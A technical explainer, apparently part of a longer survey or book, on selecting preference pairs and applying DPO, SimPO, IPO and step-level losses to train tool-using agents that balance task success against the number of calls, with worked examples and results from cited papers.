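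It's unclear how far this applies to agents, because the recipe relies on scores that roughly follow a bell curve, and pass-or-fail results don't. Pairing the best run with the worst also has a weakness that appears only with two measures, and Xiao and colleagues used a single score. For the four runs, this method keeps only A over D. Those runs differ in both success and cost, so the pair doesn't help the model learn how to trade one for the other. A developer who wants few pairs per task would do better to keep two, such as A over C for success and A over B for cost.

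### Two phases and a mix of gaps

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) kept more pairs and trained on them in two phases. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 mathematics problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking the result. A language model then gave each solution a utility between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence, with the most weight on correctness.

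The first phase pairs the best solution with each of the other seven. This uses 7 of the 28 possible pairs, or a share of 2/K for K solutions. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the other 21 dilute the training signal because they teach the model to rank inferior strategies against each other. For an agent, the equivalent is to pair the successful run that has the lowest cost with every other run.

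The second phase aims to teach the model to carry out a strategy well. Its pairs should compare solutions that use the same strategy, and most should compare an improved version with the original. Mohsin and colleagues sort these pairs into bins by the size of the gap between the two solutions and sample from each bin, so that the model also learns from small differences.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 64.2% of the problems on one benchmark before training, 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after both. Ordinary DPO on right and wrong answers reached 65.3%. The first phase was not reliable by itself, since it lowered accuracy in 6 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. (The paper's text gives 8, but its table shows 6.)

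It is hard to tell why the second phase helped. The plan called for 45% of its pairs to have a gap of at least 0.30 and 25% to have one below 0.15, but the actual shares were 32% and 43%. About three quarters of the pairs also compared two original solutions. Since each strategy had only one original solution per problem, those pairs must have compared different strategies, which the second phase was designed to avoid. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the cause either, because it changes the scores, the pairs and the number of phases together.

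### Choosing pairs by their effect on training

A developer can estimate how much each pair would help training instead of fixing the size of the gap in advance. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive such an estimate in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* and call the resulting method GAP-DPO.

Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the utilities of the chosen and rejected runs, and g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of their log-probabilities. Near the starting model, the two runs give a rough estimate of the direction in parameter space that raises expected utility:

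q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻.

This is the policy-gradient formula applied to two samples. A DPO step on the same pair moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−z) × (g⁺ − g⁻).

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and z measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the chosen run and away from the rejected one. The dot product of the two directions estimates how much the step would raise expected utility. Jin and colleagues assume that g⁺ and g⁻ are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, which makes the dot product proportional to

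σ(−z) × (q⁺ − q⁻).

For each prompt, GAP-DPO keeps the pair with the highest value. It therefore favours pairs of runs that differ greatly in utility but that the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish.

At the start of training z is 0 for every pair, so the rule picks the pair with the largest gap, which at λ = 0.05 is A over D, at 1.20. Suppose training then shifts the model towards both successes and away from both failures, so that z = 2 for the four pairs of a success and a failure. Their σ(−z) falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and A over D now scores 0.14. A over B has a gap of only 0.30, but its z is still 0, so it scores 0.15. The rule now picks A over B, which trains the model to succeed with fewer calls.

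Jin and colleagues tested the method on personalised writing, with ten candidates per prompt. They defined utility as the word overlap with what the user had written. On abstracts, the full rule and the largest gap both gave an overlap of 0.448, compared with 0.417 for the best alternative, which was to pick pairs by likelihood. On news headlines, the full rule reached 0.264 and the largest gap 0.251.

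So most of the benefit came from selecting pairs by utility, and the factor σ(−z) added little. The test measured the same kind of overlap used to select the pairs, which biases it in the method's favour. Selecting new pairs after every pass through the data gave no clear advantage. The shift from success to cost may therefore matter less in practice than in the example, although the utility tested had only one component.

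Other papers differ on whether to favour pairs with small or large gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs that DPO's own scores barely separate, which fits GAP-DPO's factor σ(−z). *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster when sampling favours large gaps that agree with the current policy. GAP-DPO gives such pairs less weight because the model already ranks them correctly. The two results may be compatible, since the pairs that speed up convergence aren't necessarily the ones that improve the final policy most.

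### Whole runs or single steps

Preferring run A over run B shows that B wasted some calls, but not which ones. A developer can narrow this down by restoring an agent's state from partway through a run, trying a different next step and letting the agent continue to the end. The original step and the new one form the pair, and the outcomes of their continuations decide which is better. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 1,150 such pairs to train a tool-using model. The DPO loss is computed only on the turns where the runs diverge.

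*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of pair on two text-based games. The table gives success rates.

| Model | BabyAI (navigation) | BabaIsAI (changing the rules of a puzzle) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 82% | 90% |
| DPO on separately sampled runs | 76% | 78% |
| DPO on steps from a shared state | 84% | 94% |

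Training on pairs of separately sampled runs made the model worse. One reason may be that separate runs tend to diverge early. 79% of their pairs fell in the first fifth of a run. When the paired runs shared a state, 56% of pairs fell in the second half, so the model also learned about later decisions.

The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes agents whose actions, such as sending an email, have irreversible effects outside the test environment. Each alternative step also needs its own continuation, which uses more calls during data collection.

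When both branches succeed, Ko and colleagues set a target for how the model should divide probability between them, instead of marking one as preferred. Each branch's share is proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference policy. If that policy splits the probability 80% to 20%, the target is 67% to 33%. Across three benchmarks, this gave an average success rate of 76%, compared with 68% for DPO on the same branches. On BabyAI, the model also recovered more often after a forced change of action, in 75% of cases compared with 70%. But a developer who wants to reduce cost needs a preference between successes, because the model learns to save calls safely from those comparisons. A reasonable compromise would be to set such a target only for successes with similar costs.

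If a developer cannot restore states, they can look for similar runs among those already sampled. *DCRM* (2025) scores every pair in a pool and favours pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality but are otherwise similar, rather than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

Another option is to pair whole outputs but check their parts. In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train an agent that operates a phone and reasons in several stages before each action. They estimate how much each stage raises the probability of the correct action. The chosen output must produce that action, and every stage must raise its probability. The rejected output produces a wrong action and has the lowest total gain. A developer could similarly exclude a successful output from the chosen ones if it contains calls that contributed nothing.

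An advantage of whole runs is that they show how the steps depend on one another. In *TriPhysBench*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on complete solutions to physics questions about videos because each calculation depends on what the agent observed and looked up earlier.

### When every run has the same result

If every run on a task succeeds, the runs can be compared only by how many calls they made, and these pairs are probably the safest for teaching a model to save calls. But a pair that differs by one call counts as much as a pair that differs by six unless the developer sets a minimum difference. Without a cap on pairs per task, easy tasks will dominate the dataset.

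*DEPO* (2025) treats each run as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing runs, so a task with only one usable run can still contribute to training. Its loss adds a bonus for desirable runs that use fewer steps and tokens.

If every run fails, the only available pairs reward failing at lower cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response that is absent from the data. This is too strong for a real language model, whose shared parameters can shift the probability of a run it has never seen, but nothing in a set of failures pushes the probability of success up.

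When every run on a task fails, the simplest option is to drop the task, though it may be worth sampling more runs first. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, 43% of batches of eight runs will contain no success, compared with only 19% of batches of sixteen. *BEACON* describes a way to direct extra samples to the prompts where they help most. The method starts with three samples per prompt and decides as it goes whether to continue, up to sixteen.

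Ye and colleagues go further and add a known successful run from the training data to every group, partly to stop policy-gradient training from drifting towards a policy that makes no calls. A developer could use such a run as the chosen side of a pair and the model's own failures as the rejected side. But if the successful run came from another model, the developer's model may learn differences in style instead of what made the run succeed.

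### Noise and lucky runs

A language model's scores vary when it judges the same run repeatedly. Mohsin and colleagues rescored 200 solutions five times each and found a standard deviation of 0.087. They take 0.17 as a bound on the error in one score, so only a gap above 0.34 is sure to have the right sign. The pairs in their smallest bin have gaps below 0.15, less than half that. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a true gap of 0.05 is reversed about a third of the time. Averaging repeated scores reduces the error, but detecting a gap half as large equally reliably takes four times as many repeats.

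A count of tool calls has no such error, so A certainly used fewer calls than B. The comparison becomes uncertain when each run stands for something more general, such as an approach to the task or the usual behaviour of a policy. Suppose one approach takes 4 calls on average and another takes 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the counts are roughly normal, comparing a single run of each puts the wrong approach ahead 36% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to 13%. Cheng and colleagues repeated their simulated treatments for a similar reason.

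Over many tasks these errors partly cancel, because the correct order is still the more common one. They no longer cancel when the developer selects extreme runs. Suppose an agent can guess the answer after 1 call and be right 30% of the time, or search with 4 calls and be right 95% of the time. Under the success-first rule, a random search beats a random guess in about 67% of pairs. But if the developer samples four runs of each kind, at least one guess succeeds 76% of the time. That guess is then the cheapest success, and the developer marks it as better than all four searches. As a result, keeping only the pairs that include the cheapest success favours guessing by about three to one, even though the full set of pairs favours searching by about two to one. To guard against this, the developer can restart several times from an early step of the cheapest success and mark that run as chosen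 only if most of the continuations also succeed.

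## How direct preference optimisation learns from the pairs

Before DPO, developers usually trained on preference pairs in two stages. They fitted a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs, and then trained the policy to raise that score with a policy-gradient method. In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one stage is enough. The optimisation problem in the second stage has an exact solution, so developers can train the policy directly on the pairs.

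### From a penalized reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the objective that GRPO uses when it includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a given task, the policy π should maximize the average, over its own runs, of

R(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)).

Here R can be any reward. Now define a new policy,

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) × exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(τ) × exp(R(τ)/β) over all possible runs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

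R(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for R in the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy.

The best policy therefore multiplies each run's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference policy produces the four runs equally often, and the rewards at 0.05 per call are 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.30 for D. At β = 1, the best policy produces A 41% of the time and D 12% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produces A 95% of the time, B 5% of the time and the two failures almost never.

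Nobody can calculate π* this way for a language model, because Z is a sum over every run the model could produce. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Any policy π is the best policy for the reward

β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z,

whose first term is the implicit reward. This term is easy to calculate, because it needs only the run's probability under two models.

The pairs come in through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. A and B are runs on the same task, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the margin

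z = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)),

and the model's predicted probability that A beats B is σ(z). Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimizing the loss

−log σ(z),

averaged over all pairs. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier that has to pick the better of two runs. It also explains why both runs in a pair must come from the same task, since β log Z would otherwise not cancel. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out every line of the algebra.

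Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be turned into an implicit reward by adding some constant for each task. Because every run on a task gets the same constant, this changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so writing the reward this way rules out nothing important.

When DPO trains an agent, the probabilities of the tools' replies appear in both π and π_ref and cancel, so the margin is a sum over only the tokens that the model wrote. But the derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to each run. An agent can't do this if a search engine returns different results for the same query, because it can't make a favourable result more likely by choosing different tokens. In that case the agent can't match π*, and DPO only approximates the best policy.

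### One update on A over B

The slope of log σ(z) is σ(−z), and π_ref doesn't contain the parameters θ. An update on the pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−z) × (∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)).

Following the first gradient makes A more probable, and subtracting the second makes B less probable. The factor σ(−z) weights the pair by the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong order, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that omitting this weight can cause a language model to degenerate.

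When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so both logarithms in the margin are zero. Therefore z = 0, the loss is log 2 (about 0.693), and the weight is one half. Updates then raise the odds of A against B, π(A)/π(B). The table shows the effect at β = 0.1.

| Growth in the odds of A against B | Margin z | Loss | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
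| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.585 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 times | 1.15 | 0.275 | 0.24 |
| 10 billion times | 2.30 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

Small changes to each token can produce a factor of ten billion, because the probability of a run is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A and B have 1,000 tokens between them, it takes a change of about 2.3% in each token's probability, up in the preferred run and down in the other. The weight never quite reaches zero, so if the labels never disagree, nothing in the loss stops the margin from growing.

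### What DPO drops and what it keeps

Suppose the dataset contains all six success-first pairs of the four runs. A wins three comparisons, B wins two and loses one, C wins one and loses two, and D loses three. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so in the first update the net weights of A, B, C and D are in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3. GRPO's advantages at 0.05 per call were 1.27, 0.65, −0.70 and −1.22. The first DPO step therefore resembles a policy-gradient step whose advantages depend only on the ranking.

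Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, prove that, in general, the DPO loss averaged over all possible pairs has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first term pushes each run's probability up or down according to how far its chance of winning a comparison is above or below one half. The second pulls the policy towards the reference policy and doesn't depend on the labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, after the first step, a run gains probability if it wins more often than the current implicit rewards predict.

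DPO needs neither a scale for the reward nor a standard deviation to divide by. But λ still doesn't affect how strongly DPO initially pushes the model towards A over B, just as it doesn't affect GRPO's push in a group where every run succeeds. Unlike GRPO's push, DPO's weakens as the model learns the pair.

DPO also needs no new runs during training, because it works on stored ones. A policy-gradient method has to keep running the agent with its tools. Lambert points out that a developer can halve the peak memory by calculating the reference policy's log-probabilities once, before training.

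The reference policy and β remain, and β partly replaces the reward scale. A pair doesn't record how much better A is, so β determines how far the policy must move from the reference before the weight on the pair becomes small. For the weight to fall to 0.09, the odds of A must grow by a factor of ten billion at β = 0.1, but only by a factor of ten at β = 1.

### When the chosen run becomes less probable

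The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen run loses probability. Suppose A and B each start at 20%. The odds of A against B grow tenfold if A rises to 40% and B falls to 4%, but also if A falls to 10% and B to 1%, so the loss is the same in both cases. In the second case, 29 percentage points have gone to other runs, possibly including the failures C and D. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the gap is large the weight is close to zero, so the loss does not push A back up.

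A single update can lower both runs. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a small step changes log π(A) in proportion to

|g_A|² − g_A·g_B,

and log π(B) in proportion to

g_A·g_B − |g_B|².

If |g_A|² is 4, g_A·g_B is 5 and |g_B|² is 9, then A's log-probability falls by 1 and B's by 4. The margin grows, as it should, but A becomes less probable. This happens whenever g_A·g_B exceeds |g_A|², which is most likely when the runs are similar and the rejected one is longer. Many cost pairs are like this, because B may do everything A does and then make six more calls.

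*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect, which it calls likelihood displacement, even in models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was fairly harmless, since much of the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more probable. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

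Their theory traces the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. They sum the model's internal representations over each response's tokens, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The result has the same form as the condition on g_A and g_B, and a high value predicts which pairs worsen the problem most. Because the representations are summed over tokens, a long rejected run probably tends to raise the value.

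*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses also fall on test data. *ChainPrune* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence about cost. It used pairs of reasoning runs in which the chosen run was shorter. Training often lowered the probability of both runs and made the model worse at reasoning.

The usual remedy is to add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen run:

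loss = −log σ(z) − α × log π(chosen) / number of tokens in the chosen run.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, solved 55.6% of them before training. Plain DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions raised this to 61.8% but made the chosen solutions less probable. With the extra term at α = 1, they became more probable and accuracy reached 73.1%. Training only on the chosen solutions gave 65.2%, so the rejected ones were useful too.

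*ChainPrune* reports that the same likelihood term repaired training on its pairs, in which the shorter response was chosen, keeping or improving accuracy while reducing token use. The term does not always help. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled ten solutions per problem from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and paired the shortest correct one with the longest correct one. On MATH-500, plain DPO raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.0% and cut the average response from 2,408 tokens to 1,930. With the likelihood term, accuracy was 91.6% and responses averaged 2,016 tokens. Plain DPO clearly did not damage this model, although the accuracy gap between the two methods is only 12 problems.

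In the success-and-cost pair C over D, the chosen run is a failure, so the term trains the model to reproduce a failed run. It seems safer to apply the term only when the chosen run succeeded.

Razin and colleagues prefer to remove the most similar pairs, which protected refusals better than adding a likelihood term. This advice is awkward when the aim is to use fewer calls, because pairs of successful runs that differ only in a few wasted calls show most clearly which calls to avoid, but are also among the most similar. It also conflicts with *DCRM*, which favours pairs that are alike in everything but quality. A developer could keep such pairs, monitor the log-probability of the chosen runs during training, and add the likelihood term if that log-probability falls.

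Other remedies change how DPO treats the rejected run or the rest of the distribution. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on a rejected run's probability, depending on how probable the two runs currently are. Ordinary DPO loses part of the pull towards the reference policy because it looks only at the labelled pairs, and Guo and colleagues restore that part. To keep the computation manageable, they treat all the runs outside the pairs as one large run, whose probability is whatever the labelled runs leave over. The loss then reflects any probability that moves from A and B to other runs. The problem isn't settled, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it critical.

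### When the cost is length

The log-probability of a run is a sum over its tokens, so longer runs have more influence on the margin. Suppose A has 200 tokens and B has 800. Making each of A's tokens 1% more probable adds about 2β to the margin, while making each of B's tokens 1% less probable adds about 8β. Training can therefore widen the margin mainly by lowering B's probability, without raising A's much.

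In ordinary chat data, the chosen response is often the longer one, and the effect is reversed. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and gives too little weight to short, sound ones, which makes models verbose. Success-and-cost data contain both cases, since the chosen run is shorter in A over B and probably longer in B over C. If the cost is measured in tokens, the size of the training signal therefore depends on the same quantity that the developer wants to trade against success.

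Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable run, which is usually the longer one. This doesn't give that run more influence on the parameter updates, because the gradient of its probability with respect to the parameters is smaller by the same factor. The remaining imbalance comes from the difference in the number of tokens between the two runs.

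The best-known remedy is to average over tokens instead of adding them up. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use

−log σ( β × average log π(chosen) − β × average log π(rejected) − γ ),

where each average is over the tokens of the run. SimPO has no reference policy at all. The number γ is a target margin, and the loss keeps pushing fairly hard until the chosen run's score exceeds the rejected run's by more than γ. A developer could set a higher γ for pairs of a success and a failure than for pairs that differ only in cost, which would bring back some information about how much each comparison matters.

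Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat pairs and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO reached 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Without the averaging, SimPO fell to 11.9% and produced long, repetitive text. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's correlation is lower than that of SimPO without averaging because dividing by the reference policy's probability removes part of the effect of length.

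SimPO does not by itself make answers shorter. In some experiments, its responses on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26% longer than DPO's. Averaging removes a bias in the loss, but any preference for short runs has to come from the labels. When Chen and colleagues labelled the shorter solution as better, SimPO averaged 1,872 tokens on MATH-500 with 92.4% accuracy, and DPO averaged 1,930 tokens with 94.0%. The choice between the two losses seems to matter little for pairs of that kind.

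Averaging doesn't stop the chosen run from losing probability either. *ChainPrune* reports that the probabilities of both runs fell under SimPO as well as DPO. After training on chat pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, and Meng and colleagues suggest falling probabilities as one possible reason.

SimPO's averaging also affects pairs that share an opening. If A and B begin with the same search, word for word, the terms for that search cancel exactly in DPO. In SimPO, each of A's tokens has a weight of 1/200 and each of B's has 1/800, so preferring A pushes the probability of the shared search up slightly. When the longer run is chosen, as with B over C, the probability of the shared opening is pushed down, although nothing was wrong with it.

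Dropping the reference policy saves memory, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without it a model could in principle degenerate despite reaching a low loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, keeps the reference policy and averages the log-ratio over the tokens of each response. It uses β = 5 on these averages. For two responses of 500 tokens each, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 on the summed log-ratios, a tenth of the usual 0.1.

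Liu, Bai and colleagues instead reduce the influence of only the tokens beyond the length of the shorter run. On chat data, this shortened responses by 10% to 40% compared with DPO. It could backfire on the pair where A is preferred to B, because the tokens after the first 200 contain most of B's unnecessary calls, and the strongest setting removes those tokens from the loss.

R-DPO, one of the methods that Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO, is more interesting for a developer who can say how heavily to penalise length. It adds α × (length of chosen run − length of rejected run) to the margin inside the DPO loss. Subtracting α × length from the reward in the objective and repeating the derivation gives the same formula. The coefficient α therefore acts as a λ for tokens that is separate from the labels, so a developer could label pairs by success alone and set the length penalty with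 α. In the Mistral experiment, R-DPO's responses were about 10% shorter than DPO's, and its win rate was 17.4%.

### Every step of the rejected run

When the model is updated on a pair that prefers run A to run B, ∇log π(B) is a sum over every token the model wrote in run B. If B's first two calls found the answer and the other six were wasted, training still pushes down the probability of all eight. Other pairs may push the probability of the useful calls back up. Training also reinforces every call in A, including any wasted ones.

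Branching the two runs from a shared state limits the damage, because the shared part cancels in the DPO loss. A step-level loss goes further and calculates a separate margin for each step,

z_t = β log(π(chosen step)/π_ref(chosen step)) − β log(π(rejected step)/π_ref(rejected step)),

given everything that came before. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports notable improvements on word problems from a method of this kind, Step-DPO, and *SteadyThought* (2026) applies the idea to separate thoughts within a long chain of reasoning.

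In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested step weights on agents that operate a phone. The cost in this study is a side effect, the exposure of personal data. For each of 151 tasks, they collected two successful runs, one by a person who put privacy first and one by a person who put convenience first. A few steps, such as refusing a permission, account for most of the difference between the two runs, so they multiplied each step's margin by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the step matters for privacy.

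With DPO, the agent scored 31.9 for compliance with the user's preference. The step weights raised this to 38.9. Removing the effect of the empty steps inserted to line up runs of different lengths raised it to 46.2, with a success rate of 65.6%. About half of the improvement therefore came from fixing a problem created by lining up the runs. DPO on the sum of a run's log-probabilities doesn't require this, so only the step weights carry over. For tool calls, a developer could give a high weight to calls that a judge marks as removable and a low weight to those the answer depends on.

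### When the pairs go stale

DPO learns from runs that the model produced before training. As training changes the model's behaviour, the pairs come to describe choices it no longer faces. Suppose the agent used to make between 2 and 8 calls and now makes between 2 and 4. The pair of a 2-call success and an 8-call success now has a large margin and so a small weight, and there may be no pair that compares 2 calls with 3. The old pairs also can't reveal a fault that developed during training, such as stopping too early on hard tasks.

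Iterated DPO deals with this by working in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model generates a new set of pairs and then trains on them (*LegalDrill*, 2026). Pang and colleagues used the model from the previous round as both the starting point and the reference policy. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% after one round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. One round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so most of the gain in the second round didn't come from more data. It could have come from the newer runs or from updating the reference policy, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

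Running DPO in repeated rounds requires more sampling. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 problems in every round, or some 225,000 per round. This reduces DPO's advantage over policy gradients, although sampling between rounds is simpler to organize than sampling throughout training. Online DPO loses nearly all of that advantage. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains that it generates new pairs from the current policy as training proceeds and uses a reward model to rank them.

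Fresh runs from the agent being trained aren't always necessary. Lambert notes that the language models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and whose rejected ones came from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. This fits a theory that the difference between two responses matters more than which model wrote them. But those pairs were for teaching general quality, whereas the number of calls an agent needs depends on what that agent knows and where it goes wrong. Another model's runs are probably a poor guide to that number.

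Updating the reference policy every round also weakens the restraint that β provides. Each round penalizes only the distance from the last model, so the policy can drift far from the original over several rounds, and errors can build up. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the labels reversed. Performance peaked after the second round and dropped in the third. To counter this, they use a weighted average of all earlier models' parameters as the next reference policy. Labels from a checker and a call counter contain fewer outright errors than that, but lucky runs have a similar effect. If the successful run with the fewest calls in each batch is often a guess, every round trains the agent to guess more, and the next batch contains more guesses.

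## What trade-off the trained policy makes

DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it fits an implicit reward to every run even though the developer never has to score one. The gaps between these rewards determine how much probability moves from one run to another, so the trained policy trades success against cost at some rate. That rate depends on which runs the developer sampled, which pairs they kept and how long they trained.

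### Labels that never disagree

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two options' scores from how often judges disagree about them. The success-first rule always ranks A above B, and no finite gap gives a probability of 100%, so the best fit is an infinite gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one of two actions always wins, DPO's optimum gives the other zero probability, whatever the value of β. They also trained a policy on three actions with one comparison per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always choosing the top action at every β they tried. With the four runs, the equivalent policy always produces A (a success with 2 calls).

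Human labels cause the same problem if people judge each pair only once, as in some public datasets. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss then has a minimum that doesn't depend on the reference policy. In practice the reference policy still matters, because training starts there and early stopping, weight decay or limited capacity keeps the model from reaching the minimum. But the derivation of DPO assumes no such restraints. In a small simulation by Hu and colleagues, DPO and the penalized reward objective gave almost the same policy without weight decay, but the two policies became considerably different as weight decay increased. After one pass through the data, the implicit reward gap between A and B therefore depends more on how far training got than on how much better A is.

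β is also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that DPO's β equals the weight on the KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise in the judges' choices. A fixed rule has no noise, so no finite β corresponds to a given penalty.

A developer could make the gaps finite by randomizing the labels. At λ = 0.05, A would beat B with probability σ(0.30), or 57%, and B would beat C with probability σ(0.65), or 66%. With enough data, DPO would then recover the weighted sum, but only because the developer had already chosen λ.

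Hu and colleagues change the loss instead. They fit the policy's odds of producing run A rather than run B directly to the preferences, and add a penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), that becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any run the reference policy can produce. If the reference policy produces two runs with equal probability, the same run is always preferred, and the penalty weight is 1, the best policy produces the preferred run 75% of the time instead of 100%.

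### IPO and the win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded score with a win rate. Write w(τ) for the probability that run τ beats a run drawn from the distribution μ that supplied the samples. IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the objective behind DPO with w in place of the reward, so the best policy has the same form:

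π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) × exp(w(τ)/β) / Z.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so training can't multiply the odds of one run against another by more than exp(1/β).

The developer doesn't have to calculate any win rates. Write u(τ) for log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)). For a pair in which x beat y, the IPO loss is

(u(x) − u(y) − 1/(2β))².

The loss asks for the same gap in every pair, and these demands conflict. If A leads B by 1/(2β) and B leads C by as much, then A leads C by twice the gap that the loss asks for. The result is a compromise, which we can find by setting the derivative with respect to u(x) to zero. When both runs are independent draws from μ, run x is the winner with probability w(x) and the loser with probability 1 − w(x), so

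u(x) − average of u = (w(x) − (1 − w(x))) / (2β) = (w(x) − ½) / β.

So u(x) equals w(x)/β plus a constant. Z absorbs the constant, so the optimum is the policy π* above. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique if the samples cover every run the reference policy can produce.

If the four runs are sampled equally often and a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate under the success-first rule is 3.5/4, or 0.875. It beats the other three runs and ties with itself. The table compares the resulting policy with the one that maximizes the weighted sum at λ = 0.05. Both start from equal probabilities and use β = 0.1.

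| Run | Win rate | Probability under IPO | Reward | Probability under the weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (success, 2 calls) | 0.875 | 91.8% | 0.90 | 95.3% |
| B (success, 8 calls) | 0.625 | 7.5% | 0.60 | 4.7% |
| C (failure, 1 call) | 0.375 | 0.6% | −0.05 | 0.007% |
| D (failure, 6 calls) | 0.125 | 0.05% | −0.30 | 0.0006% |

The win rates are evenly spaced. Going from B to A saves six calls, going from C to B turns a failure into a success, and each step adds 0.25. In the weighted sum, the step from C to B adds more than twice as much as the step from B to A, and the two would be equal only at λ = 1/13 (about 0.077). DPO begins with the same even spacing as the win rates, since its first update on the six pairs had net weights in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3.

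Bounded gaps also limit what IPO can correct. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the fixed margin may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. At β = 0.1, the loss on a single pair is zero at a gap of 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 148. If the reference policy produces C 1,000 times as often as B, C is still almost seven times as probable as B at zero loss.

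### Different samples, different scores

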